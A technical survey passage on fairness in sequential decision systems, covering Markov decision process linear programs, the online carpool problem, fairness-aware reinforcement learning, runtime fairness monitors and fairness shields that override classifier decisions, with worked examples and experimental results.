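The agent must also be able to get from the starting state to the part of the process where it will use these shares. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) adds unknowns for this first phase: the expected number of times the agent uses each action before it settles, and the probability that it settles in each state. The agent settles in an end component, which is a set of states and actions within which it can stay forever and travel from any state to any other. For each end component that is not contained in a larger one, the probability of settling there must equal the total share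 of steps spent there.

The linear program has at most two unknowns per action and one per state. With 1,000 states, five actions in each and 20 users, it has at most 11,000 unknowns and about 3,000 equations. Each additional user adds only one equation. The program grows in proportion to the process, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the test also takes polynomial time. An opponent is harder to deal with than a random environment, which gives only one system, because each of the opponent's memoryless strategies gives a different system and there may be exponentially many.

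*LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021) extends the program to logical requirements, such as eventually answering every request. The tool *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) finds strategies for such specifications. One of its examples requires the agent to spend at least 60% of its time in certain states.

### Equal on average or equal on every run

Suppose an agent starts in a state where it can serve user 1 indefinitely. It can also move permanently to a second state, where it can serve only user 2. The agent flips a fair coin once. If it lands heads, the agent stays and serves user 1 forever, and if it lands tails, the agent moves and serves user 2 forever. Each user's expected share of the service is one half, but in every run the agent serves only one of them.

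The linear program above accepts this agent because it describes averages over all possible runs. Křetínský uses almost the same example to show that a strategy may need memory. A memoryless agent that moves with any positive probability will eventually move, and one that never moves serves only user 1. To get equal expected shares, the agent must remember whether it has already flipped the coin.

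Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a file server that gives 20% of users a connection of 2,000 kB per second and the other 80% only 20 kB per second. The average is 416 kB per second, which may satisfy the server's owner, but most users get far less.

To exclude the one-time coin flip, we require equal service within each of the largest end components C:

the sum of x(s, a) over the actions in C that serve user i = (1/k) · the sum of x(s, a) over all actions in C, for every user i.

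Křetínský makes the same change to a different constraint, which sets a minimum frequency of visits to certain states, so that the minimum holds on almost every run. In the coin example, each of the two states is an end component that serves only one user. The new condition forces all the shares to zero, so the program has no solution.

If we add a way back from the second state to the first, both states belong to one end component and the program has a solution again. The agent that flips one coin is still unfair on every run, but an agent that keeps moving between the states can be fair. So when the condition holds, some strategy gives equal shares with probability 1, but the agent still has to use such a strategy.

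Brázdil and colleagues show how to build one. They adjust the solution slightly so that every action in the component has a positive share. In each state, the agent picks actions at random in proportion to their shares. This keeps it moving around the whole component and brings the long-run shares as close to equal as desired, without memory. To make them exactly equal, the agent follows better and better approximations for longer and longer periods, like the growing rounds on the two-mode machine. That machine is a Markov decision process without randomness, so exact balance can still require infinite memory.

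A designer can also combine the two kinds of guarantee. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives algorithms that optimise averages over runs while guaranteeing minimum levels on individual runs with a chosen probability. The algorithms take polynomial time in the size of the process.

### Bounded difference stays hard

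Users' counts can drift far apart even when their long-run shares are equal on almost every run. The coin-tossing scheduler gives two users equal long-run shares, but the difference between their counts after n steps has a standard deviation of √n, which is 100 after 10,000 steps. With probability 1, the difference eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

An agent that tosses this coin could alternate instead, but it may have no such remedy when the randomness comes from the environment. In the earlier game, the agent picks a clause of "(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y)" and the environment picks a literal in it to favour over its negation. An environment that acts as an opponent can prevent equal service in this game.

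If a fair coin picks the literal, the agent can alternate between (not-x or y) and (x or not-y), which gives each of the four literals the same chance of being picked over two rounds. All four users then get equal shares with probability 1.

The agent still can't keep the differences bounded. Let S be the number of times the coin has picked x or y, minus the number of times it has picked not-x or not-y. The clauses (not-x or y) and (x or not-y) each move S up or down by one with equal probability, and (x or y) always moves it up. Whatever the agent does, the next 100 moves all go up with probability at least 1/2¹⁰⁰. Over an endless run, 100 upward moves in a row are therefore certain to happen eventually, and the same is true of any other number of moves. S therefore exceeds every limit, so x or y gets arbitrarily far ahead of its negation.

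The same argument works for every formula that can be made true. If a formula can't be made true, the agent's earlier rule keeps every difference within 4, however the coin lands. So deciding whether an agent can achieve bounded difference with probability 1 is still at least as hard as any problem in coNP, even though the test for balance now takes polynomial time. This is an inference from the reduction, not a published theorem about equal service.

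### The carpool problem

The carpool problem, which Fagin and Williams introduced in 1983, allows for users the agent could not have served, unlike the requirements so far. Each day some members of a group share a car, and the agent must choose one of them to drive without knowing who will travel on later days. A person's fair share is 1/m of a drive for each day they travel in a group of m. Someone who has travelled 30 times in a pair and 20 times in a group of four should have driven 15 + 5 = 20 times. The unfairness is the largest gap between any member's number of drives and their fair share.

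Ajtai, Aspnes and colleagues generalise this to long-lived processes that share tasks in *Fairness in scheduling*. They also show that studying pairs is enough, because larger groups change the achievable unfairness by at most a factor of two. For pairs, researchers usually measure discrepancy, which is the number of times a person has driven minus the times they have been a passenger. This is twice the gap between their drives and their fair share.

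Under one simple rule, each pair takes turns driving. With n people, everyone has at most n − 1 partners and is at most half a drive away from their fair share with each, so the unfairness never exceeds (n − 1)/2. *Fairness in Carpooling* halves this bound to (n − 1)/4 by arranging who drives first in each pair, so that nobody goes first with many more than half of their partners. Naor points out that a person's unfairness under this rule depends on how many people they travel with rather than on the size of the whole group. If a coin flip decides who goes first in each pair, the expected discrepancy is O(√(n log n)), according to *Online Carpooling using Expander Decompositions* (2020). For any deterministic rule, some sequence of pairs leads to unfairness of at least order n.

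A different rule, called Greedy, always picks whichever of the two people has the lower discrepancy. An opponent can force discrepancies to grow under any deterministic rule. For example, if there are ten people and every discrepancy lies between −4 and 4, two people must have the same discrepancy, because there are only nine possible values. The opponent puts those two in a car together. One discrepancy goes up by one and the other goes down by one, so the sum of all the squared discrepancies rises by 2, whoever drives. That sum can't exceed 10 × 16 = 160 while everyone stays in this range, so someone must reach 5 or −5 by the 81st ride. With n people, the same argument shows that the opponent can force a discrepancy of order T^(1/3) in T rides, as long as T is at most n³.

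Ajtai and colleagues proved only that Greedy keeps the discrepancy within order √T. Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* by proving that Greedy achieves order T^(1/3). Under Greedy, the sum of squares rises by at most 2 per ride, so it never exceeds 2T. Their new step was to prove that if anyone reaches a discrepancy of D, at some point about D people had discrepancies averaging about D. The sum of squares was then of order D³, so D is at most of order T^(1/3). The discrepancy under Greedy also never exceeds n, so the unfairness stays bounded however long the carpool lasts.

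Random choices help the agent a great deal if the sequence of pairs is fixed in advance, but not if the opponent sees each choice before picking the next pair. For a fixed sequence, Lei (2026), in *Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary*, gives a randomised rule that keeps the discrepancy within O((log T)^(1/3)) with high probability, the best possible order in the worst case. For a million rides, T^(1/3) is 100, while (log T)^(1/3) is about 2.4, ignoring constants.

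If the two discrepancies differ by more than 27, Lei's rule always picks the person who is behind to drive. Otherwise, it picks at random, with probabilities that make large discrepancies about as rare as under a bell curve. A discrepancy of D again requires an earlier group of about D people with a total discrepancy of order D². For any particular group, the probability of such a total shrinks like exp(−D³), up to constants in the exponent. There are only about T · exp(D²) groups to consider, so D is unlikely to be much larger than (log T)^(1/3).

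The pairs may also be random themselves. The main bounds are:

| How pairs arrive | Agent's rule | Largest discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent sees all past choices | Greedy | order min(T^(1/3), n), the best possible |
| Any sequence fixed in advance | Lei's randomised rule | O((log T)^(1/3)) with high probability |
| Random pairs from the whole group | Greedy | order log(log n), in expectation |
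| About n random pairs, where everyone has the same number of possible partners | Greedy | O((log n)^(1/3)) with high probability |

Lei's result is mainly of theoretical interest for now. For any realistic number of rides, its explicit bound keeps the discrepancy below 300 with a probability of over 99%. Greedy's bounds are n and 4 · T^(1/3) for n people and T rides, so Lei's bound is better only with more than 300 people and over 420,000 rides. Nobody yet knows whether Lei's rule can run in polynomial time.

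### Learning to be fair

If nobody knows the probabilities, an agent can learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy, or strategy. Policies usually depend only on the current state, which is enough to maximise an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the current state is not enough for fairness, which depends on who has already received what.

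They also argue that it matters when we assess fairness. Suppose countries A and B each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. A could get all of its doses in the first two months and B in the last two, or each could get 10,000 a month. Both plans end equally, but the first leaves B waiting. Alamdari and colleagues define a status function, which gives each person's standing after any history, such as the number of doses received. They then distinguish four ways of scoring it:

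- Long-term fairness scores only the final status.
- Periodic fairness scores the status at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness scores it after every step.
- Bounded fairness scores it at chosen events, such as each millionth dose. Despite its name, it sets no bound on count differences.

They add a memory to the state so that the policy can depend on past service. They prove that a finite memory can track the status if and only if the status has finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. Total counts fail this test because they grow without limit. A difference between counts passes if the memory tracks it up to a fixed limit and, beyond that, records only that the limit was exceeded.

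The FairQCM algorithm uses the fact that the agent's memory doesn't affect how the environment responds. After each real step, it works out what the reward would have been if the past counts had been different, and learns from these imagined cases too. The basic version stores a separate value for every combination of state, memory and action. This version provably converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if it keeps trying every combination and reduces its learning rate suitably.

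In one experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut is wasted if the agent offers it to someone absent. The reward is zero if the doughnut is wasted, and otherwise the sum of log(count + 1) over the customers, which favours equal counts. FairQCM earned higher total scores than the other learning methods, including one with the same memory but no imagined cases. However, it also trained on batches of 2,048 examples instead of 64, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

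In the shop, an agent without memory could pick at random among the customers present. Everyone's long-run share would be equal, but after 100 steps each customer would have about 20 doughnuts, with a standard deviation of 4. An agent that remembers the counts can keep them closer together by favouring whoever has the fewest.

The other main experiment simulates a bank that lends to four people in two groups, one with initial credit scores of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The reward penalises the difference between the two groups' loan counts, and the bank must also make a 10% profit. All the methods met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness scores.

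In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) point out that a memory of total service needs more and more possible values as time passes, which slows learning. They instead multiply each user's past total by a factor γ below 1 before adding the latest service. If one service counts as 1, the discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In their experiments, agents learned fair policies with this memory but failed with undiscounted totals as the runs got longer.

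Discounting also changes what the agent tries to equalise. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is the only user for ten steps, and then Bob joins. An agent that remembers everything then serves Bob ten times in a row. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always helps whoever has the lower discounted total serves Bob five times and then alternates, so Alice stays five or six services ahead forever. This may be reasonable, since Bob wasn't there at the start, but the agent would forget an unfair lead just as easily. If the aim is equal counts, the agent can also keep its memory small by storing only the differences between users' counts, provided the policy keeps those differences bounded.

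Some fairness measures depend on whether a decision was correct as well as on who benefited. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) therefore adds feedback to the Markov decision process, such as how well an applicant performs after being hired. For large populations, *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) trains policies on the proportions of users in each state instead of tracking each user. This works because its fairness measures don't depend on which user is which.

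All these methods maximise a score, and a policy with a high average score can still leave one user far behind on a particular run. A designer who needs a firm limit on how far any user falls behind can add a shield, a separate program that overrides some of the policy's decisions.

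## What can be detected and enforced from a finite record of decisions?

A shield must include a monitor, a program that tracks the agent's decisions as they happen. At any moment the monitor has only a finite record, but most of the requirements so far concern endless plays. The monitor can detect the step at which some of these requirements are violated, but no finite record can show a violation of the others.

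Suppose users' counts may never differ by more than 2. In the record 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, user 1's lead reaches 3 at the fifth step, and no later decision can undo the violation. A requirement is a safety property if every play that violates it reaches a step after which no continuation can meet it. A monitor can raise an alarm at that step, but it can never confirm that an endless play meets the requirement, because the next step may break it.

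Balance, by contrast, doesn't depend on how a play begins. After any record, the agent might serve all users in turn forever, which satisfies balance, or serve only user 1 forever, which violates it. A finite record therefore can't confirm or refute balance. The same is true of bounded difference with an unspecified C. Both are liveness properties, meaning that every finite record has some continuation that satisfies them.

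A monitor that also has access to the game graph can sometimes detect that balance is lost for good, for example when the play enters a part of the graph where the agent can only serve user 1. A designer can also replace a liveness property with a stronger safety property. For bounded difference, this means choosing a value of C. For balance, the designer can require that no count difference exceeds 4√n after n steps, which implies balance because 4√n/n tends to zero. The machine with two modes can't achieve bounded difference, but its count differences stay within this limit even as its blocks grow.

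### Estimating the long-run share

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, study monitoring using a sequence of coin tosses, where heads could mean that the agent served user 1. The monitor can track the exact share of heads so far by storing one number, R. After toss t, it replaces R with (x + (t − 1)·R)/t, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

A finite record of tosses doesn't limit the possible long-run share of heads unless we make assumptions about the process that produces them. Suppose a process gives tails for the first k tosses and heads forever after, where k may be infinite. The long-run share of heads is 1 if k is finite and 0 if it is infinite. While the record contains only tails, the monitor can't rule out either case, so the only interval sure to contain the long-run share is the full range from 0 to 1.

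If every toss uses the same coin, the monitor can give a useful interval. With an allowed error probability of δ, the interval after t tosses is R ± √(log(2/δ)/(2t)). For δ = 5% and 1,000 tosses, the interval extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of R.

The 5% chance of error applies separately to each moment, so someone who watches the interval forever will almost certainly see it miss the true value at some point. An interval with a 95% chance of never missing has to be wider. Cano and colleagues give a formula that makes it 9.4 percentage points either way after 1,000 tosses. A regulator who checks once a year can use the narrower interval, but an alarm that runs continuously needs the wider one.

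The single-coin monitor can be wrong when a process uses more than one coin. Suppose one coin gives heads 90% of the time, another gives heads 10% of the time, and the process rarely switches between them. The long-run share of heads is one half, but the record may contain mostly heads for a long time, and the monitor would then report a bias with high confidence. A correct monitor needs a bound on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the tosses. In the simplest case, a mixing time of τ steps makes the interval 3√τ times as wide. For τ = 100 it is 30 times as wide, so the monitor needs 900 times as many tosses for the same precision.

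### Comparing rates between groups

Many automated decisions are about people who arrive in an order the agent doesn't control. A bank can't lend to members of a group who never apply, so equal counts would be a strange requirement. The usual measures compare rates instead. Let n(g) be the number of people from group g who have appeared and n₁(g) the number the agent has accepted. Demographic parity requires the acceptance rates of groups a and b to be close:

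|n₁(a)/n(a) − n₁(b)/n(b)| ≤ κ,

where κ is a threshold such as 0.1. Like the carpool problem, this allows for how often the agent had a chance to serve each side.

Equal opportunity uses the same formula but counts only people whose correct decision is "accept", such as applicants who would repay a loan. It assumes that someone later finds out the correct decision. This is a strong assumption in lending, because usually nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

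These measures involve ratios of counts that keep growing. Monitors built from finite automata can't check statistical properties of this kind, so *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) uses monitors with counters or registers.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue for checking fairness requirements during operation because proving them in advance is often infeasible for decision systems, which may contain complex learned components and accept a huge range of inputs. They write the requirements in RTLola, a language for monitors that compute new streams of values from incoming data and raise an alarm when a condition becomes true.

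*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool from the same group, with operators for conditional probabilities that let a requirement such as demographic parity fit on one line. In a test on data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the new operators shortened the specification from 30 lines to 13. The tool can compute rates over the whole record or over a recent window. It can also pull early estimates toward a value chosen in advance, which helps because the raw gap in acceptance rates is already 1 after one acceptance in group a and one rejection in group b.

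Baumeister and colleagues also applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires Google to report to a public database. Automated systems consistently made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German content, the share varied widely, often falling below 80% and approaching 100% at weekends. They suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. The monitor detected the difference in handling, but the records don't show whether the automated decisions were worse.

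### Correction requires control

A shield can change an agent's decisions, but it doesn't give the agent more power over the environment. An agent with a shield is still an agent, so if the environment has a winning strategy against every agent, that strategy also defeats the shielded one. In the lock example, no scheduler can keep the difference in calls below 2, so no shield can either.

The shield also has to act before a violation happens. Suppose the limit is 2, job 1 is one call ahead and the scheduler is about to give it the lock again. The difference is still within the limit, but a double call would raise it to 3. The shield can't interrupt a job that holds the lock, so it must give the lock to job 2 now. To decide when to do this, the shield uses the list of positions that are not yet lost, which the backward search for a fixed limit produces.

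The shield is also limited by how slowly shares change in a long record. Cano and colleagues prove that one more decision can change an average over t decisions by at most 1/t. If user 1 has received 700 of the first 1,000 services and user 2 the other 300, the shares will take 400 more decisions to become equal, even if user 2 receives every service. A shield that starts late may therefore be unable to meet a deadline even if it controls every decision.

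A shield that can overwrite every decision from the beginning can easily meet the requirement by ignoring the agent and always serving whoever is behind. Cano and colleagues show that a rule of this kind keeps the share within 1/t of its target. But the agent presumably had reasons for its choices, so the harder problem is to meet the requirement while changing as few of them as possible.

### How a fairness shield chooses

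*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for an agent that accepts or rejects people one at a time. For each person, a shield receives their group, the classifier's recommendation, and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision without information about who will come next. The shield doesn't need access to the classifier's internals or the person's other features.

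The shield incurs a cost only when its decision differs from the classifier's recommendation. The cost can reflect the classifier's confidence, so that overriding a clear recommendation has a higher cost than overriding a borderline one. Bias here means the gap between the two rates, or zero if one group has had nobody to count. Among all shields that keep the bias at or below κ after T decisions on every possible run, Cano and colleagues look for the one with the lowest expected total cost. They call it FinHzn, for "finite horizon".

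They compute it backwards from the last decision. Let v(h) be the lowest expected cost still to come after history h. Once all T decisions are in,

v(h) = 0 if the bias is at most κ, and v(h) = ∞ otherwise.

For a shorter history, let θ(x) be the probability that the next input is x, which consists of a group, a recommendation and a cost c. Then

v(h) = the sum over all inputs x of θ(x) · min{ v(h, follow), v(h, override) + c },

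where "h, follow" is the history after the shield follows the recommendation. The infinite cost makes the shield avoid every decision that could lead to a violation. Among the remaining options, it picks whichever has the lower expected cost.

The probabilities θ come from knowledge of the classifier or from past data. If they are inaccurate, the shield may interfere with the classifier's decisions more than necessary, but it still guarantees fairness. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Cano Córdoba (2025) adds the condition that the estimate must give a positive probability to exactly those inputs that can occur.

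### Two decisions by hand

Suppose T = 2, κ = 0.1 and the fairness criterion is demographic parity. Each person is equally likely to come from group a or group b. The classifier recommends acceptance for 90% of group a and 20% of group b. Overriding a recommendation costs 0.1 or 1, with equal probability, so the average cost is 0.55.

If both people come from the same group, the bias is zero. If they come from different groups, they must get the same decision, because each group's rate is then either 0 or 1. The expected cost after the first decision depends on how likely the second person is to need an override:

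| First person | Second person who needs an override | Expected cost still to come |
|---|---|---|
| from a, accepted | from b, recommendation to reject | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
| from a, rejected | from b, recommendation to accept | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.055 |
| from b, accepted | from a, recommendation to reject | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.0275 |
| from b, rejected | from a, recommendation to accept | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.2475 |

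Suppose the first person comes from group a and the classifier recommends acceptance. Following the recommendation gives an expected cost of 0.22. Rejecting the person gives 0.055 plus the cost of the override. If an override costs 0.1, the total is 0.155, so the shield overrides the classifier. If it costs 1, the shield follows the recommendation. If the classifier recommends rejecting a first person from group b, the shield likewise overrides it when this costs only 0.1. The shield never overrides a recommendation to reject a first person from group a or accept one from group b.

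The expected total cost, averaged over all first inputs, is about 0.165. It would be about 0.204 for a shield that always followed the first recommendation and corrected only the second. Intervening early therefore lowers the average cost, although it sometimes changes a decision that would have caused no violation.

In this example the shield sometimes rejects someone from group a whom the classifier would have accepted, because it predicts a rejection in group b. Rejecting both people satisfies demographic parity just as well as accepting both. A designer who prefers one of these outcomes has to express that preference in the costs.

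Cano Córdoba works through a longer case, with 50 applicants and κ = 0.2. After 48 applicants, the company has accepted 12 of 24 from group a and 17 of 24 from group b. The gap is 0.208, which exceeds κ but is allowed before the deadline. The next applicant is from group b, and the classifier recommends acceptance. If the shield agrees, it must accept the last applicant if they are from group a and reject them if they are from group b, whatever their qualifications. If it rejects the current applicant, the gap falls to 0.18 and it can accept or reject the last one. The shield compares the known penalty for an override now with the expected penalty for one later.

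### From histories to counters

The recursion appears to need a separate value for every history. With two groups, two recommendations and a single cost, each step has four possible inputs and two possible decisions, so there are 8¹⁰⁰ histories of length 100, about 2·10⁹⁰.

Under demographic parity, the final bias depends only on how many people from each of the two groups have appeared and how many from each group the agent has accepted. Two histories with the same four counts therefore have the same v, and the shield can store one value for both. For histories of up to 100 steps, there are about 4.6 million combinations of these counts.

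If a fairness measure depends on p counters, each at most T, the computation takes O(T^p · |X|) time, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Equal opportunity also requires a counter for people who should have been rejected, and storing the latest decision until the correct decision is known.

The same method could work for a scheduler with k users. It would track the k − 1 count differences and the number of steps, and check at the end that no difference exceeds C. To meet this test, the shield would change the scheduler's choices at the lowest expected cost. This is an inference from the general method, which works with any requirement that depends on a fixed set of counters.

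A FinHzn shield for demographic parity always exists, because rejecting everyone gives zero bias. However, when one group is rare, the guarantee can force the shield to accept almost everyone or almost no one from the other group. Suppose T = 100 and κ = 0.1, and the first 99 people all come from group a. If the last person comes from group b, that group's acceptance rate will be 0 or 1. To keep the bias within κ in that case, the shield must have accepted at most 9 or at least 90 of the first 99, even if nobody from group b arrives.

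### Fair periods need not add up

Regulators often check a system at regular intervals. Cano and colleagues call a shield periodically fair if the bias over the whole record is at most κ after T decisions, 2T decisions and so on. Between these checks, the bias may exceed κ.

Reusing the same FinHzn shield in each period looks like an obvious solution, but it can fail badly. In this example, the two groups have equal acceptance rates in each period:

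| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 9 of 10 (0.90) |
| Second period | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 10 of 100 (0.10) |
| Both periods | 91 of 110 (0.83) | 19 of 110 (0.17) |

Over both periods, the acceptance rates are 0.83 for group a and 0.17 for group b, because most of group a arrived when acceptance was easy and most of group b when it was hard. This effect, Simpson's paradox, can produce a gap of almost any size. Cano Córdoba describes two periods of T people each. The first has one person from a and T − 1 from b, all rejected, and the second has T − 1 from a and one from b, all accepted. For T = 50, the overall acceptance rates are 0.98 for a and 0.02 for b.

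Equal counts don't have this problem. If two users receive the same number of services in each period, they also receive the same number overall. Rates can't be summed this way because each one has its own denominator.

Cano and colleagues propose three shields for periodic fairness, and each guarantees it under a different assumption.

Static-Fair reuses the FinHzn shield. It is guaranteed to work if each group's denominator is the same in every period, because the overall gap is then the average of the signed gaps in the individual periods. For demographic parity, the denominator is the number of people from the group who appear. Even a small deviation can break the guarantee. For example, three of five people from a and two of four from b might be accepted in the first period, then two of four from a and two of five from b in the second. The gap is 0.1 in each period, but overall it is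 5/9 − 4/9, or about 0.11.

Static-BW (BW stands for "bounded welfare") keeps both groups' acceptance rates between fixed levels l and u in every period, with u − l at most κ. A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each period, so it also stays between l and u. The two groups' overall rates therefore differ by at most κ.

Static-BW works only if each group has enough people in every period. In a group of two, the only possible acceptance rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a range from 0.2 to 0.4 is unattainable. For a range from l to u, at least 1/(u − l) people per group are enough, or ten for a range of width 0.1. If a group is smaller than that, Static-BW has no requirement to enforce in that period. It may also restrict the agent unnecessarily, since acceptance rates of 50% in both groups are equal but violate a range from 0.2 to 0.3.

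The Dynamic shield is recomputed at the start of each period from the counts so far, so it can correct an earlier imbalance. Small groups can make success impossible here too. Suppose that after 100 people, the agent has accepted one of two from group a and 49 of 98 from group b, and κ is 0.05. In the next period, 99 people from group b arrive first. If the last person also comes from b, group b's rate must be within 0.05 of one half. If that person comes from a, group a's rate becomes one third or two thirds, and group b's rate must be within 0.05 of one of those. Group b's first 99 decisions must be made before the last person arrives, and no rate for group b works in both cases.

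Cano Córdoba gives this example with κ = 0.1, but a shield can still succeed there by steering group b's rate toward 0.42 and adjusting group a's to match. The Dynamic shield's formal assumption rules out such cases. It requires 1/n(a) + 1/n(b), computed with the totals at the end of the next period, to be at most κ plus the current bias. This condition is sufficient for a shield to exist but not necessary.

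Static-BW and Dynamic shields stop intervening if their assumptions fail beyond repair during a period, which is most likely when one group is rare. The system then has no protection until the next period.

### What the experiments found

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets: Adult (income prediction), COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. The groups differed by race, gender or age. For each dataset they trained an ordinary neural network and four others with methods designed to reduce bias. They used thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 and simulated 30 runs per setting, with horizons of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity.

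Without a shield, 42.46% of runs violated demographic parity according to the paper's detailed results (its main text gives 44%), and 65% violated equal opportunity. With a FinHzn shield, no runs violated either property, as the theory guarantees. For demographic parity, half of the shielded runs ended with a bias below 42% of the threshold. For equal opportunity, half ended below 21% of the threshold.

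Computing a shield took about a second and 30 MB of memory for demographic parity, and 1.5 seconds and 1.3 GB for equal opportunity.

The main drawback of shielding was lower accuracy. Cano Córdoba defines utility loss as the drop in accuracy relative to the accuracy without a shield. For demographic parity with κ = 0.1, the ordinary classifier's utility loss was between 0.5% and 9%. Networks trained to be fair tended to lose somewhat less because they needed fewer corrections, but the loss depended more on the dataset than on the training method.

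For equal opportunity, the losses were close to what the classifier would lose if the shield rejected everyone. The following figures are for the ordinary classifier with κ = 0.1:

| Dataset | Accuracy without a shield | Accuracy if everyone is rejected | Loss from rejecting everyone | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 91% | 89% | 3% | 3% |
| Adult | 85% | 75% | 12% | 12% |
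| COMPAS | 65% | 54% | 16–17% | 18–19% |
| German Credit | 75% | 30% | 60% | 54–59% |

This comparison is not in the paper, but it suggests that the shields rejected almost everyone. Rejecting everyone satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, since the acceptance rate for qualified people is then zero in both groups. Accepting everyone would satisfy it too, and on German Credit it would give 70% accuracy instead of 30%. The shield computation may not have favored accepting everyone, because the experiments treated acceptance and rejection as equally likely recommendations. A more accurate θ, or a higher penalty for rejecting qualified people, might therefore help a lot. Loosening the threshold to 0.2 reduced the loss on German Credit to between 25% and 36%.

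In the periodic experiments, the researchers used only the ordinary classifier, with ten periods of 50 decisions and 20 runs per setting:

| Shield | Measure | Assumption held | Fairness held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | demographic parity | 0% | 95.7% |
| Static-Fair | equal opportunity | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | demographic parity | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Static-BW | equal opportunity | 4.1% | 56.4% |
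| Dynamic | demographic parity | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic | equal opportunity | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well even though its assumption never held, which suggests that extreme swings in the mix of applicants were rare in these simulations. A designer can't count on such swings being rare in a system where the mix changes with the season or the economy. Static-BW did worse despite its stricter goal, because it often stopped intervening.

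The Dynamic shield was fair in every run, but it is hard to explain why its assumption under demographic parity is reported to hold in 100% of runs. In the Bank Marketing data, only 2.6% of people belong to the smaller group, or about three of the first 100. With κ = 0.05, the assumption as stated requires at least ten of the first 100. It could hold only if the simulated runs included a much larger share of people from that group than the dataset does.

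For demographic parity with κ = 0.1, the Dynamic shield also had the smallest utility loss, at 0.5% to 2.1%. Static-Fair lost 2% to 9% and Static-BW 6% to 12%. Most of the Dynamic shield's loss came in the early periods. As the record grows, each decision changes the rates less, so a system already close to the threshold needs fewer corrections. But the Dynamic shield needs new computation before every period. Cano and colleagues consider this acceptable for a bank but recommend the static shields for fast applications such as online advertising.

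All four shields assume that the agent's decisions don't affect who applies later. But a bank that rejects many people from one group may receive fewer applications from it. The recursion can handle this if θ depends on the history in a known way, but Cano and colleagues leave the details to future work.

A deadline also places the burden mostly on whoever arrives just before it. With the 50 applicants, the decision about the last person may depend entirely on their group and the counts so far. A designer who can accept a small chance of failure may prefer a shield that adjusts decision probabilities throughout the run.

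## How can decisions be steered toward equal rates in the long run?

A shield can also work without a deadline, by overriding decisions at random throughout the run with a probability that rises as the record becomes more unequal. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) calls such a program an energy shield.

Their main example is a website that shows each visitor an advert from one of two companies. Both have bid the same amount, so each should get half of the adverts. The website's algorithm picks company 1 with a fixed probability p, independently each time, and the shield either keeps the pick or switches to the other company. Let M(t) be company 1's share of the first t adverts, after any switches. The designer specifies three things:

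- The running target is an interval that should contain M(t) at every step after a start-up period, such as 0.4 to 0.6.
- The limit target is a set inside the running target that should contain the value M(t) converges to, such as 0.49 to 0.51.
- The burn-in time is the length of the start-up period. It is necessary because the share can take only a few values at first. After four adverts, for example, it can be 0.5 or 0.75 but nothing in between.

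The running target is a safety property, and the limit target is a liveness property. Because a random process can leave any interval by chance, the shield only has to meet the running target with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

### Nudging instead of forcing

The shield's energy function ζ gives the probability of an override for each possible share. It is smooth and shaped like a bowl. It equals zero at one share, the pivot κ, and never decreases as the share moves away from the pivot in either direction. If the current share μ is at or below the pivot, the shield keeps every pick of company 1 and switches a pick of company 2 with probability ζ(μ). If μ is above the pivot, it does the reverse. The next advert therefore goes to company 1 with probability

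f(μ) = p + (1 − p) · ζ(μ) if μ ≤ κ, and f(μ) = p · (1 − ζ(μ)) if μ > κ.

Suppose the algorithm picks company 1 with probability 0.65. One suitable shield has its pivot at 0.4 and uses ζ(μ) = 1 − exp(−26.2 · (μ − 0.4)²):

| Company 1's share so far | Chance that the shield switches a pick of company 1 | Chance that company 1 gets the next advert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.45 | 6% | 61% |
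| 0.50 | 23% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 23% |

When the share is below 0.5, company 1 gets the next advert more than half the time, so the share tends to rise. It tends to fall when it is above 0.5.

### Why the share converges

Let Z(t) be 1 if company 1 gets advert t and 0 otherwise. The share then changes by

M(t) = M(t − 1) + (Z(t) − M(t − 1)) / t.

When the share is μ, it changes by (f(μ) − μ)/t on average, which is zero only at a fixpoint, where f(μ) = μ. The function f has exactly one fixpoint because it never increases as μ grows, and this fixpoint lies between p and the pivot.

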